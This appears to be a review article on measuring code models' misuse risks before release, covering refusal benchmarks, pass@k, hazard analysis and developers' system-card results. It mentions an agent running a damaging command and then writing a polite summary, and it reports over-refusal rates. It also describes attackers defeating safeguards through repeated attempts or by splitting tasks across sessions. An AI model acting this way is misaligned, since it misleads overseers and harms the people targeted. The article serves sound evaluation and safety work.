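# Measuring the Intentional-Harm Risks of Code Models Before Release

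## Code models, intentional harm and what counts as a measurement

A code model is a language model trained or tuned mainly to write software. Programmers use code models to complete functions, find bugs and translate programs between languages, and newer products also run commands and edit files for the programmer. Someone who wants to break into a company's network, defraud its customers or design a weapon can use many of the same abilities. Developers, government institutes and academic groups therefore test code models for misuse, ideally before release, and publish the results as numbers. Those numbers are often called "risk", though one may be the share of security puzzles a model solved and another the share of harmful requests it declined.

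Intentional harm is harm that a user sets out to cause with the model's help. Accidents, biased output and careless bugs do not count as intentional harm, however serious their effects.

### Where code models begin and end

In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) assessed Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. They defined code synthesis models as those with specific training in writing code, such as a general model that a developer fine-tunes on pure code. They excluded models that can write code only because a small part of a broad training set happened to be code. They conceded that there was no "hard and fast distinction" between the two kinds.

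In 2022 it was still fairly easy to tell code models from general-purpose ones. Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub, and it did best on problems that fitted inside one function or module. Coding agents have since blurred the distinction. An agent wraps a model in software that lets it run a command, read the result and try again, and the model is often a general-purpose one that also drafts letters and answers medical questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, singles out the ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as what separates agents from earlier models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both general-purpose models.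 Defining code models by training data alone would exclude them. Evidence about such models is in scope whenever they work as coding agents, and tests should then cover the model together with its tools.

### A published standard for measuring intentional harm

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, is unusually explicit about what counts as measuring intentional harm. It awards developers up to 100 points, one for each kind of information they disclose about their main model. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) scored 14 developers on reports they submitted themselves. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed on 85.3% of the 1,400 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion, and the developers could then contest the result.

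One of the 100 points is for "intentional harm evaluation". To earn it, a developer must have rigorously evaluated the relevant risks and reported the results by the model's first release. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), the report on one group of developers, includes the scoring note, which defines rigorous evaluation as "precise quantifications of the model's behavior" in relation to the risks. The harms it lists include fraud, disinformation, scams, cyberattacks, the design of weapons or pathogens, and illegal uses in general. The developer needs clear evaluations of more than one such risk, although results on standard, broad benchmarks are usually enough.

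Under these conditions, a statement that experts looked for misuse and found nothing alarming would fail because it gives no number, and a careful study published three months after launch would fail because it came too late. But the indicator does not specify what the number should measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is even less specific, with a single indicator for evaluating "risks" of any kind.

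### How StarCoder earned the point

StarCoder is an openly downloadable code model from BigCode, a research collaboration supported by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow. Its developers ranked first in the May 2024 index, with 85 points against an average of 58, and earned all seven points in the risks category. Hugging Face had scored zero in that category in the October 2023 index, with a different partner, the BigScience research project, and a different model, BLOOMZ.

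StarCoder's developers cited one piece of evidence on intentional harm, the model's results on a benchmark called "Asleep at the Keyboard". Stanford CRFM gave them a point for this, explaining in one line that the benchmark assesses insecurity in code. It gave them a second point, based on the same benchmark, for an intentional-harm evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. The developers had also listed the benchmark among their tests of ordinary programming capability.

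*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark to measure how often Copilot suggests insecure code to a programmer who hasn't asked for it. It uses 89 scenarios, each a short, incomplete program that a naive programmer could easily finish in an unsafe way. A typical one was a login page whose database query an outsider could tamper with. Copilot proposed up to 25 completions for each scenario. The researchers discarded those that would not compile and checked the rest for the weakness the scenario targeted, mostly with an automatic code scanner and otherwise by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 finished programs contained the weakness. StarCoder's developers reused 40 of the scenarios on StarCoderBase, the model they then tuned further to make StarCoder. Of its 1,000 completions, 855 were valid, and 340 of those, again about 40%, were insecure.

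This number is a useful measure of careless bugs. It does not measure help given to an attacker, because the user in every scenario is an honest programmer, and any attacker is someone else who later finds and exploits the flaw. Pearce and colleagues did not examine whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses they counted, since that would have required a model of the attacker. The test also includes no requests to attack anything, so we can't learn from it how a model would respond to one.

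A model's rate of insecure suggestions can fall while the danger of misuse rises. A model that understands security poorly will write many flawed programs and score badly on the benchmark, but it will be of little use to a criminal. One with an excellent understanding may score well because it writes safe code by default, yet be far better at finding flaws in other people's software.

The award is partly defensible, because insecure code gives attackers more targets, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats it as a cybersecurity risk in its own right. When CSET gave five models the same prompts, almost half of the resulting snippets contained bugs, some of which attackers could potentially exploit. But CSET's three risk categories are models generating insecure code, attacks on the models themselves, and knock-on effects such as feedback loops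 in training. None covers a user who asks for help with a crime. Even on a generous reading, StarCoder's evidence addressed only one harm on the index's list, and the scoring note calls for several. The index scores disclosure, so the point is best read as a record that the developers published a reproducible security test on time, not as a finding that the model is safe.

### Quantities that go by the name of risk

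The central problem in StarCoder's case was a confusion between two quantities. People use at least six others, and they often mistake evidence about one of them for evidence about another.

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, whether or not it would agree to. Evaluators often measure it on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that refusals do not hide ability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, recommends raising performance as far as possible with better prompts, supporting software and further training. If a real attacker could invest more than the testers did, the developer should allow for that gap when interpreting the result. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, since a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. *The Singapore Consensus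 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

Willingness is how often the model complies when someone makes a harmful request. It is separate from capability, since a weak model may agree to everything but provide nothing useful, and a strong one may refuse nearly every plainly worded request. The strength of safeguards is how much effort it takes to get past all the protections, including refusal training, monitors, account enforcement and limits on access. The refusal rate on plainly worded requests is a poor guide to how well these safeguards would hold up against a persistent adversary. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

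Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. The direct way to measure it is a controlled trial in which one group has the model and another does not. The result depends heavily on what the second group may use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses public documents, search engines and ordinary software as the baseline, which is stricter than a comparison with nothing. According to the paper, companies' tasks, criteria and reporting also differ too much for anyone to compare their results. Nor is there an agreed limit on how much uplift is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, describes one policy that sets its limits at "material uplift" but never specifies how much uplift is material.

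Actual misuse is what people have done with a model after release. It is the only one of these quantities that consists of real events, but how much of it is counted depends heavily on who is watching. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that the developer of a downloadable model does not, by default, see how anyone uses it. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees more, but it may not be able to tell whether a request to find flaws in a program comes from an attacker or the program's owner. A low incident count can therefore mean little misuse or poor detection.

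Khlaaf and colleagues used "risk" as engineers do, to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For example, a 1% chance each year of a break-in that costs $50 million is an expected loss of $500,000 a year. No test of a model can supply such a figure alone. The U.S. AI Safety Institute stresses that harm usually requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that attackers' motives and resources and society's defences also matter. A model could be very good at one task while another, such as obtaining a controlled material, stops nearly everyone. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that its scores do not measure realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are applied to its output.

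Probability and severity are so hard to estimate that some experts would not base release decisions on them. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, a response by the governance research group GovAI to an earlier draft of the same American guideline, argued against deciding whether to deploy a model by comparing a risk estimate with a fixed limit. GovAI wanted the guideline to refer to thresholds more broadly. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards. It is easier to check than a risk limit, but it is a less direct measure of the harm that people care about.

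### Marginal risk

Any of these quantities can be large for reasons unrelated to the model under test. Scams and break-ins were common before language models existed, and attackers can find some of what a model provides on the first page of a web search. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technology.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, the risk that exists without the model, and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that the model adds risk, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier misuse studies, each on a different threat, and found gaps in six. They concluded that those six studies could not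 establish an added risk on their own, but not that the studies were wrong. Their preliminary analysis, from February 2024, also rated the marginal risk from open models as low for automated vulnerability detection. The models UK AISI tested in April 2026 are far more capable at cyber tasks, so that rating is now of historical interest, but the method remains more useful.

Much of the disagreement about marginal risk is about which baseline to use. Suppose that novices complete some harmful task 10% of the time with a search engine, 20% with last year's model and 22% with a new one. The new model adds two percentage points over last year's model and twelve over the search engine. A developer who always compares with the latest rival can report a small increase at every release while the total keeps growing. A critic who always compares with a world before language models will attribute to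 each new release the increases that earlier models had already caused. Comparing with the latest model is appropriate for a decision about one release, provided that the older model will remain available, while comparing with the search engine is appropriate for judging the technology as a whole.

A code model's risk depends on how people can access it as well as on what it can do. A downloadable model may match a closed one on every test and still add risk, because users can strip out its safeguards and the developer can never recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, depending on the capability. UK AISI treats that lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar abilities circulate without the same safeguards. A fair baseline for an open release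 is therefore the closed model as people can use it, with its monitors and account bans in place. Kapoor and colleagues caution that those protections also have flaws, so nobody should assume that the closed release is safe.

### Repeated attempts and pass@k

Code is cheap to generate and often easy to check, so evaluators commonly let a model try a task several times. The measure called pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

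pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, the chance that it fails 12 times in a row is 0.8^12, or about 0.07, so it has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. One evaluator could therefore report a success rate of 20% and another a rate of about 93% for the same model on the same task.

Comparisons between models shift too. The table sets this model beside an imaginary older one with a 10% chance per attempt.

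| Attempts allowed | Older model (10% per attempt) | Newer model (20% per attempt) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| 12 | 72% | 93% | 21 |
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | about 0.5 |

The newer model is twice as good with one attempt, but the two are practically indistinguishable with 50. Someone who looked only at the 50-attempt row would conclude that the new release adds almost nothing.

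The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. A 20% average over a set of tasks may mean that the model has a one-in-five chance on each task, or that it always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest. In the second case, 12 attempts still yield 20%. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by running the repeated attempts and reporting results for each task.

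The realistic number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. Someone working on a private copy of a program can fail hundreds of times with little consequence and will usually know when an attempt has worked. On a live network with alert defenders, one failure may end the attack, so the single-attempt figure is more realistic.

If the released version of the newer model declined nine requests in ten at random, its success rate per attempt would drop from 20% to 2%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts would still be about 22%. Repeated attempts have the same effect in tests of safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a rate of about half of attacks succeeding within ten attempts, which would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent, and a developer could truthfully publish either number.

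## Expert analysis: which misuses to test for

A success rate covers only the tasks in the evaluation, however many attempts the evaluator allows. Expert analysis usually guides the choice of tasks. Security specialists, biologists and policy staff work out who might misuse a model, what those people would need from it and how much damage could follow, and testers then build or pick tests to match. In 2021, Codex became the first code model to come with a published analysis of this kind.

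### What OpenAI found about Codex

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen and colleagues considered attackers ranging from people with little skill to well-funded, highly organised groups, and tested Codex on several tasks such attackers might give it. Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could supply parts for them. It struggled to write inputs that inject commands into databases, but easily wrote a routine for encrypting every file in a directory. It was worse at finding software flaws than rudimentary rule-based scanners. Training on code gave it no advantage over ordinary language models in writing the cover stories for phishing messages.

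The researchers also talked to professional threat analysts and watched online forums, where they saw enthusiasm for models trained on code but no mention of using language models to write malware. They concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", but they thought a model that writes the same program differently each time could help malware escape antivirus software that looks for known patterns.

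Most of these findings compare Codex with something attackers already had, so they are an early form of marginal-risk analysis. But Chen and colleagues described them in words, without success rates, so a later team could not repeat the tests on a new model and measure the change. Chen and colleagues also predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that depend on context, such as a missing permission check, which rule-based scanners tend to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes that model's tests and safeguards, reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, so the 2021 findings are out of date.

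### The Codex hazard analysis, step by step

The method behind OpenAI's assessment remains more useful than its results. Khlaaf and colleagues adapted it from hazard analysis, which engineers use on systems whose failure can kill people. Engineers usually know roughly what a system can do and how it fails before they begin. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the researchers measured its capabilities first.

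One evaluation of Codex used programming requests graded by how much reasoning each required. Codex handled two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced a correct program when the task required coordinating several processes running at once. The evaluation was slow because an expert had to read and classify the output.

The researchers then listed hazards from six sources: applications of the model, its alignment with users' intentions, system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Intentional harm was a small part of the list, which also covered biased code, unclear licences and lost jobs. The published summary includes two broad misuses. Malicious laypeople might build aerospace, nuclear or defence technology that otherwise only states could produce, and cheaper machine learning might lower the cost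 of disinformation, deepfakes, surveillance and facial recognition.

Each hazard received a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E. The top severity, "catastrophic", included any hazard that could cause a death or permanent total disability, while "minor" meant an injury or error with no lasting harm. Each combination led to a decision:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
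|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| 2: critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review |
| 3: major | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept after review | Accept after review |
| 4: minor | Accept after review | Accept after review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

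One worked example was a state or political group using Codex to help build a weapons system. The researchers rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. They proposed limiting how fast users could send requests and how many helper functions the model could generate, then re-rated the hazard 3E, less severe but still improbable. It is unclear why limiting requests would make a weapon less lethal rather than less likely. The new rating also had no practical effect, since 1E and 3E lead to the same decision. Codex's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs, an accident rather than a misuse, was initially rated 2B, which required the researchers to stop and fix it.

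Khlaaf and colleagues proposed mitigating each risk until the burden of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit, a standard rule in British safety law. They separated measures that a developer could take at once, such as documentation and limits on access, from longer-term research. They declined to rank the measures, because the right order depends on the system. Their worked examples also included ways to check that the controls worked, such as repeated capability tests.

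Those repeated tests matter because the probability grades depended heavily on what Codex could not do. The researchers graded the weapons hazard "improbable" because the model was weak, without citing how many groups wanted such a weapon or how often they failed for other reasons. A more capable model could have moved the hazard to 1D, which senior managers must decide, or to 1C, which means stopping. The researchers acknowledged that they could not always put numbers on probability and severity. Their grid ranks hazards and lets others challenge the reasoning, but it cannot be used to predict the number of attacks.

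### From single tasks to campaigns

By 2026, OpenAI was starting from the harm and working back to the skills needed to cause it. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding agent released in February of that year. The agent was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a capability threshold in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI examined past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and found that every one had required three skills: finding advanced exploits of practical use, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The company matched a benchmark to each skill, using professional-level security puzzles for finding exploits, an emulated network for complete attacks, and a set of real web-application flaws for consistency.

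If severe harm requires all three skills, a model that clearly lacks one is below the threshold. By this reasoning, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, which OpenAI considered "necessary but not sufficient" for High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule it out.

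The inference has a gap because a study of severe attacks can show what they had in common, but not how often attackers with the same skills fail. Whether nine in ten such groups failed or 999 in 1,000, the successful cases would look the same. The past attackers were also people, whereas a model that can make thousands of attempts for little money might do severe harm without being consistent. Failing the consistency test would then be less reassuring than OpenAI assumed. OpenAI also did not name the incidents when it set out the three skills, so outsiders can't check whether all the incidents fit.

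OpenAI also changed its unit of analysis, concluding that the most serious cyber risks are best judged by operations or campaigns, not by single actions. A campaign is sustained and coordinated, often relies on custom tools, and has a goal such as espionage, coercion or large-scale disruption. OpenAI contrasted such campaigns with "conventional cyber abuse", its term for opportunistic and fairly simple crimes such as phishing, password theft, basic malware and some ransomware attacks.

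For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI gave a practical reason for looking at campaigns. A user can spread a harmful job over several sessions, accounts and tools so that every step looks permissible by itself. A test that scores one request at a time would miss this. OpenAI had by then placed Astra at "Critical", the level above High, and it named three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
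- disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- a major intrusion into international financial systems, with losses in the billions of dollars.

For each scenario, OpenAI considered whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to find flaws, turn them into reliable exploits, chain the steps together and keep an intrusion going. It considered both small and well-resourced groups.

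The biological analysis follows the same pattern but is harder to check. OpenAI studied three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and used them to test its safeguards. It showed the details to selected outside reviewers but did not publish them because they could help an attacker. This secrecy is reasonable, but other outsiders have to trust that the scenarios are the right ones. To prepare for more capable models, OpenAI began work on four more scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped it identify the main bottlenecks: creative ideas, novel design, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and laboratory automation.

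### Why bottlenecks matter, and why they do not give rates

A bottleneck is the step at which most attempts fail. Suppose that a campaign has four independent steps, and that a certain kind of attacker succeeds at three of them 90% of the time and at the last 5% of the time. The chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 3.6%.

Raising one of the easy steps from 90% to 99% lifts the total to about 4.0%, while raising the hard step from 5% to 20% lifts it to about 14.6%, four times the original figure. A model that improves only an easy step might look impressive on a benchmark but add little risk, so it is useful to ask experts which step is hard.

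If experts misidentify the bottleneck, even a well-made test measures the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI hypothesizes that novices who pursue biological weapons are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, and most of its tests for the High level in biology depend on that hypothesis. Experiments with people can check it more directly than further discussion among experts can.

Even a correct list of steps does not show how often harm will occur. In the example, 14.6% is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes each year also depends on how often people try, which threat models rarely estimate. It would be about 1.5 with 10 attempts a year, but only about 0.003 with one attempt every 50 years. Expert analysis can identify plausible attackers, the routes open to them and the steps where a model might help, and it can expose harms that no test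 covers, but estimates of how often people try have to come from other sources.

### Which misuses the main documents cover

Developers and public bodies have turned analyses like these into lists of categories, and the lists differ most over ordinary crime. The table compares seven of them, including the Transparency Index's 2024 list and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline, NIST AI 800-1. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are company policies on severe risks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The model cards from xAI, Grok's developer, accompany its model releases. "No" means that the document does not give the harm its own category, though the organisation may still address it.

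| Document | Misuse categories | Scams and fraud | Disinformation | Conventional weapons | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index, 2024 | Cyberattacks, weapons, pathogens, fraud, scams, disinformation, illegal uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, under weapons in general | Only where illegal |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber; nuclear and radiological under research | No | No, removed in 2025 | No | No |
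| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | No | No | Only as an example of a research field | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), cyber, harmful manipulation | No | Partly, under manipulation | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation | No | Partly, under manipulation | No | No |
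| NIST AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025 | Detailed guidance on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber | No | No | No | No |
| xAI's card for Grok 4, August 2025 | Chemical, biological, cyber, persuasion | No | Partly, under persuasion | No | No |

Chemical and biological weapons appear in every row, at least by implication, and cyberattacks appear in all but one. Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and one for automated research. None of the four is for cyberattacks, the misuse most closely tied to writing code. The automated-research threshold mentions weapons development as a field where fast progress could be dangerous, but Anthropic's evaluations for it currently cover only AI research.

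Surveillance has almost disappeared from lists of misuses to test for. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues listed it among the things a code model might make cheaper, along with disinformation and military technology. A model that writes software to track people's phones or recognise their faces could do serious harm without approaching any of the companies' thresholds. The omission is hard to justify on grounds of capability, since current models write such software far better than Codex did.

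A single company can also keep two different lists of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The last category includes influence operations and election interference, which are close to what OpenAI had dropped from its own policy. But OpenAI sets capability tiers only for the first three categories and calls manipulation exploratory. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation. Even where the category exists, it mainly concerns campaigns aimed at the public, so it doesn't cover someone who tricks pensioners out of their savings one at a time.

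### Rare catastrophes or frequent crimes

OpenAI removed persuasion, which scams and disinformation both rely on, from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it can be measured and could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the Codex analysis put a single death in its top category.

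One argument for such a high bar is that testing for the gravest harms takes scarce specialists, and a policy that covers every harm may cover none of them well. Anthropic likewise wants its policy to concentrate on the worst outcomes, which it defines as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to its rules for users and its research on social effects. OpenAI added that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would keep prohibiting political manipulation and investigating misuse. Another argument is that an engineered pandemic cannot be undone, whereas a developer can learn from early cases of fraud and adjust its safeguards.

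Critics objected at once, as Fortune (2025) reported. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agreed that persuasion is partly a problem for society to address but argued that OpenAI is still responsible for it. Its author had considered persuasion one of the best features of the earlier version because similar policies elsewhere lacked it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but said on X that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters here because many code models are fine-tuned versions of general ones. OpenAI's policy still covers a derived model if its capability rises unexpectedly, but somebody has to notice the rise.

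Comparing expected losses is not enough to decide which misuses to test for. If a model enabled fraudsters to take an extra $2,000 from each of a million people in a year, the loss would be $2 billion. A 1% yearly chance of a $200 billion cyberattack has the same expected loss, but that falls to $200 million if the true chance is 0.1% and rises to $20 billion if it is 10%. No one can reliably tell from a threat model which of these probabilities is right, whereas police reports and bank records give at least a rough idea of losses from fraud. People who favor focusing on catastrophes can reply that it is reasonable to pay extra to avoid disasters society could not recover from, and that good records of fraud exist precisely because society survives it.

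A policy that counts harm by incident can exclude fraud, however large the total loss. In the document written for regulators, OpenAI counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe harms. The imaginary fraud above totals twice that amount, but no single theft exceeds $2,000. The same threshold applied to total losses would include it.

Measuring scams would also help people who care only about catastrophes. OpenAI noted that security puzzles do not test phishing or the use of false identities, and counted both among the abilities that turn isolated exploits into a campaign. Its research categories include social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, where an autonomous attack requires it. An evaluator who leaves out deception because fraud is less serious may therefore underestimate the risk of a catastrophic attack.

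Tests for everyday misuse are feasible. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a taxonomy of harmful programming scenarios, which the researchers turned into handwritten prompts. People judged a sample of the models' responses, and the researchers trained an automatic grader on those judgments so that they could score many models without having people judge every response. The scores reflect a model's willingness to help more than the damage that would follow, and they don't cover harms missing from the taxonomy. But they let developers measure misuses that the severe-risk policies leave out.

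OpenAI's strongest practical objection is that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before release. This is plausible for a model on the company's own servers, since the difference between a charity's appeal and a fraudster's often lies in who sends it and how many they send. The objection is much weaker for downloadable code models, because developers can't monitor or recall them, and only tests run before release can still change the decision to release.

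## Refusal and safeguard tests: will the released system help?

The simplest way to test for misuse before release is to ask the model for something harmful and see whether it helps. A refusal test does this many times and reports how often the model refuses. This rate covers only the model's own responses. Users of a finished product also face monitors, account bans and access limits, but someone who downloads a model does not. Developers have therefore begun to test whole systems as well as bare models, and the two kinds of test can give very different results.

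### How a refusal test is built

Testers start with a set of harmful requests, usually based on a list of banned uses. They add legitimate requests on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They send both sets to the model, often several times, and a grader decides whether each response gave real help. The test measures the share of harmful requests that the model answered and the share of legitimate requests that it refused, called the over-refusal rate.

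The grader can be a person, a program that searches for phrases of refusal, or another language model with a written rubric. Searching for phrases is quick, but it misses cases where a model apologises and then supplies the program. It also counts agreement followed by useless code as harmful help. OpenAI reports how often a model's response and actions stay within its safety policies, so a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can count as safe. Actions matter because a coding agent can run a damaging command and then write a polite summary.

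### Benchmarks from 2023 and 2024

Meta's CyberSecEval, released in December 2023, was an early test of this kind for code models. It included about 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the seven models that Meta tested complied with 53% of them on average. Models that were better at coding, such as Meta's own Code Llama, complied more often. CyberSecEval 2, released in April 2024, added borderline but harmless requests. Average compliance with attack requests had fallen to 28%, but one version of Code Llama refused 70% of the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, the test would have made that model look safe rather than over-cautious.

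RMCBench, published in 2024 by Jiachi Chen and colleagues, tested 11 models on 473 prompts about malicious code. The models refused 29% of the prompts on average, including 40% of those that described the program in words but under 12% of those that supplied existing code to work on. RedCode, from the same year, tested 19 coding agents. It had 4,050 cases in which an agent might run something risky and 160 prompts that asked for harmful software. The agents were less likely to reject a risky operation described in ordinary language than one written as code, roughly the reverse of the RMCBench pattern. A refusal rate measured on one form of request is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

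AgentHarm, released in October 2024 by researchers at the security company Gray Swan, UK AISI and elsewhere, has 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories of harm, including fraud and cybercrime. It measures both whether an agent refuses a task and how much of the task it completes. The completion score helps identify models that agree to everything but cannot finish the work. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks and got a harm score of 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% and scored under 14%. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, and the prompts have been public for two years or more, so a high refusal rate today could partly reflect training on the prompts.

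### What developers publish about malicious coding

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model released in July 2026, includes a refusal test for the coding agent Claude Code. The test includes 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware or for software that monitors people without their consent. It also includes 61 sensitive but permitted prompts, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times with the agent's usual tools and instructions, but without the additional safeguards that may apply after release.

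| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |

Sonnet 5 refused the largest share of malicious requests, about three percentage points more than Opus 5, but it also failed on more than 8% of permitted requests, compared with 0.2% for Opus 5. Many security professionals would find Sonnet 5 noticeably worse to work with, and the gain in refusals is small.

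Opus 5 did not refuse in 11% of the malicious runs. If it had an independent 11% chance of helping each time it received any of the prompts, someone who sent the same prompt ten times would have about a 69% chance of getting help at least once. If it always helped with about seven of the 61 prompts and never with the rest, resending a prompt would make no difference. The test also does not show whether the malware worked.

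The instructions a product gives the model also affect the rates. On a broader test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave harmless responses 96.3% of the time with no product instructions and 98.5% with the Claude.ai website's instructions. Over-refusal rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. A company that builds its own product on the model may use different instructions and get different rates.

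Most developers' severe-risk policies omit surveillance, but Anthropic's 112-task test of malicious computer use covers it, along with unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. Opus 5 refused 93.75%, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8, mostly because it declined more requests to compile information on private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

xAI's model cards report the opposite figure, an "answer rate" for harmful requests. The company's risk policy of August 2025 made a rate below 1 in 20 on restricted requests a condition for release. With independent attempts, a model exactly at that limit would give a user about an even chance of one answer in 14 tries.

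OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives refusal rates on a "golden set" of malware requests written by its policy experts. The first model in the series, codex-1, refused 98% of the requests, and GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused all of them. The test was then saturated, so it could show whether a later model was worse at refusing but not whether it was better. OpenAI also trained the models not to refuse legitimate work that resembles malware, such as low-level operating system programming, but the golden-set score measures only refusals of malware requests.

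### Why chat tests say little about a coding agent

Codex cards also include tests for banned content in ordinary conversation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that it did not consider these tests "reflective of real-world risk" for a model focused on coding. It had said the same about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it did not intend for conversation. The tests also deliberately used difficult conversations in which earlier models had responded badly, so the error rates do not measure how often the model goes wrong in normal use.

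The remark is sensible, and it also applies to many older benchmarks. A coding agent typically receives a folder of files, a set of tools and a short instruction. Whether its work is harmful may depend on what the files contain or whose computer the commands reach, and a chat prompt includes neither. But a developer that dismisses the chat results needs better evidence to replace them.

OpenAI built a separate cybersecurity test for GPT-5.3-Codex that included both chats and agent tasks. It combined real user data with synthetic cases of situations that are rare in real use. OpenAI used automatic classifiers and grouped similar prompts to find difficult examples, and added attack and defence scenarios based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The requests ranged from benign to banned. GPT-5.3-Codex followed OpenAI's policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly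 less often than GPT-5.2-Thinking, a general model.

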